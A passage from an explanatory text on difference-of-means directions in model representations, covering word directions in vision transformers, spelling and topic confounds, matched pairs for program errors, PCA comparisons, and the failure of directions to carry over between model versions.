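Vision models can also contain directions for words. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) placed 1,481 words on 96 photographs. For each picture, they made a control with the lettering scrambled into a patch of texture. For each word, they averaged the differences between the two versions, which is a difference of means for matched pairs. They then subtracted the average over the vocabulary to remove what all written words share.

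They then checked whether each country's capital was among the ten items nearest to the country, out of 1,560 others. The capital was among those ten for 60 per cent of countries in the two largest DINOv3 models, which learned from images without captions or labels, and for 55 per cent in CLIP-B, which learned from images with captions. The figure was at most 2 per cent in the older DINOv2 models and an untrained network. The offsets from countries to their capitals were also consistent, as in word2vec.

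Spelling still had a strong influence. In the same two DINOv3 models, a word's ten nearest neighbours included its synonym in only 6 and 10 per cent of cases, but included a word that differed by one letter in about 61 per cent. So the directions contain some meaning, but someone comparing two sets of written words would need to balance their spelling as well as their topics.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, includes a difference of medians alongside the difference of means to limit the influence of outliers.

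### Which lessons carry over

With thousands of texts instead of a few seed words, the means differ less by chance, and confounders become the main concern. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 reasoning problems with 200 factual questions in a small Qwen model. A single difference of means classified 99.75 per cent of them correctly, the same as a classifier using all 1,024 coordinates. But a classifier based only on word frequencies got 96 per cent right. Mathematical problems and trivia questions use different words, so the direction may mostly separate their subjects. An earlier version of the comparison was even weaker, because text length alone classified about 96.5 per cent correctly.

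Matching the two sets more closely is the natural remedy, but the match has to suit the intended use. Ribeiro and colleagues made small errors in correct programs, so each pair differed only in the error. On one benchmark, the resulting direction was 83.3 per cent accurate on new pairs of this kind. When it was used to pick a correct program from four independent attempts at a task, its accuracy was only 19.6 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A direction computed from ordinary failed attempts reached 56.7 per cent. A direction that detects small edits to correct programs therefore does not necessarily detect wrong solutions.

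The same study supports the difference of means over PCA. Across 576 combinations of settings, it was the only choice of method that generally did better on both benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because the PCA method subtracted the average offset first, a problem described earlier. Which tokens worked best depended on the benchmark. With a neutral prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 48 to 54 per cent for the last token. On the other benchmark, the last token did better, with 65 to 75 per cent compared with 50 to 64.

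Finally, a direction applies only to the model it was computed from. A direction in GloVe does not apply to word2vec, and the same is true even of two versions of one model. Nabi compared the Qwen model with a version trained further on mathematical problems. Reasoning and recall were still perfectly separable, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. A user who updates a model therefore needs to compute the direction again, even if the old one worked perfectly.
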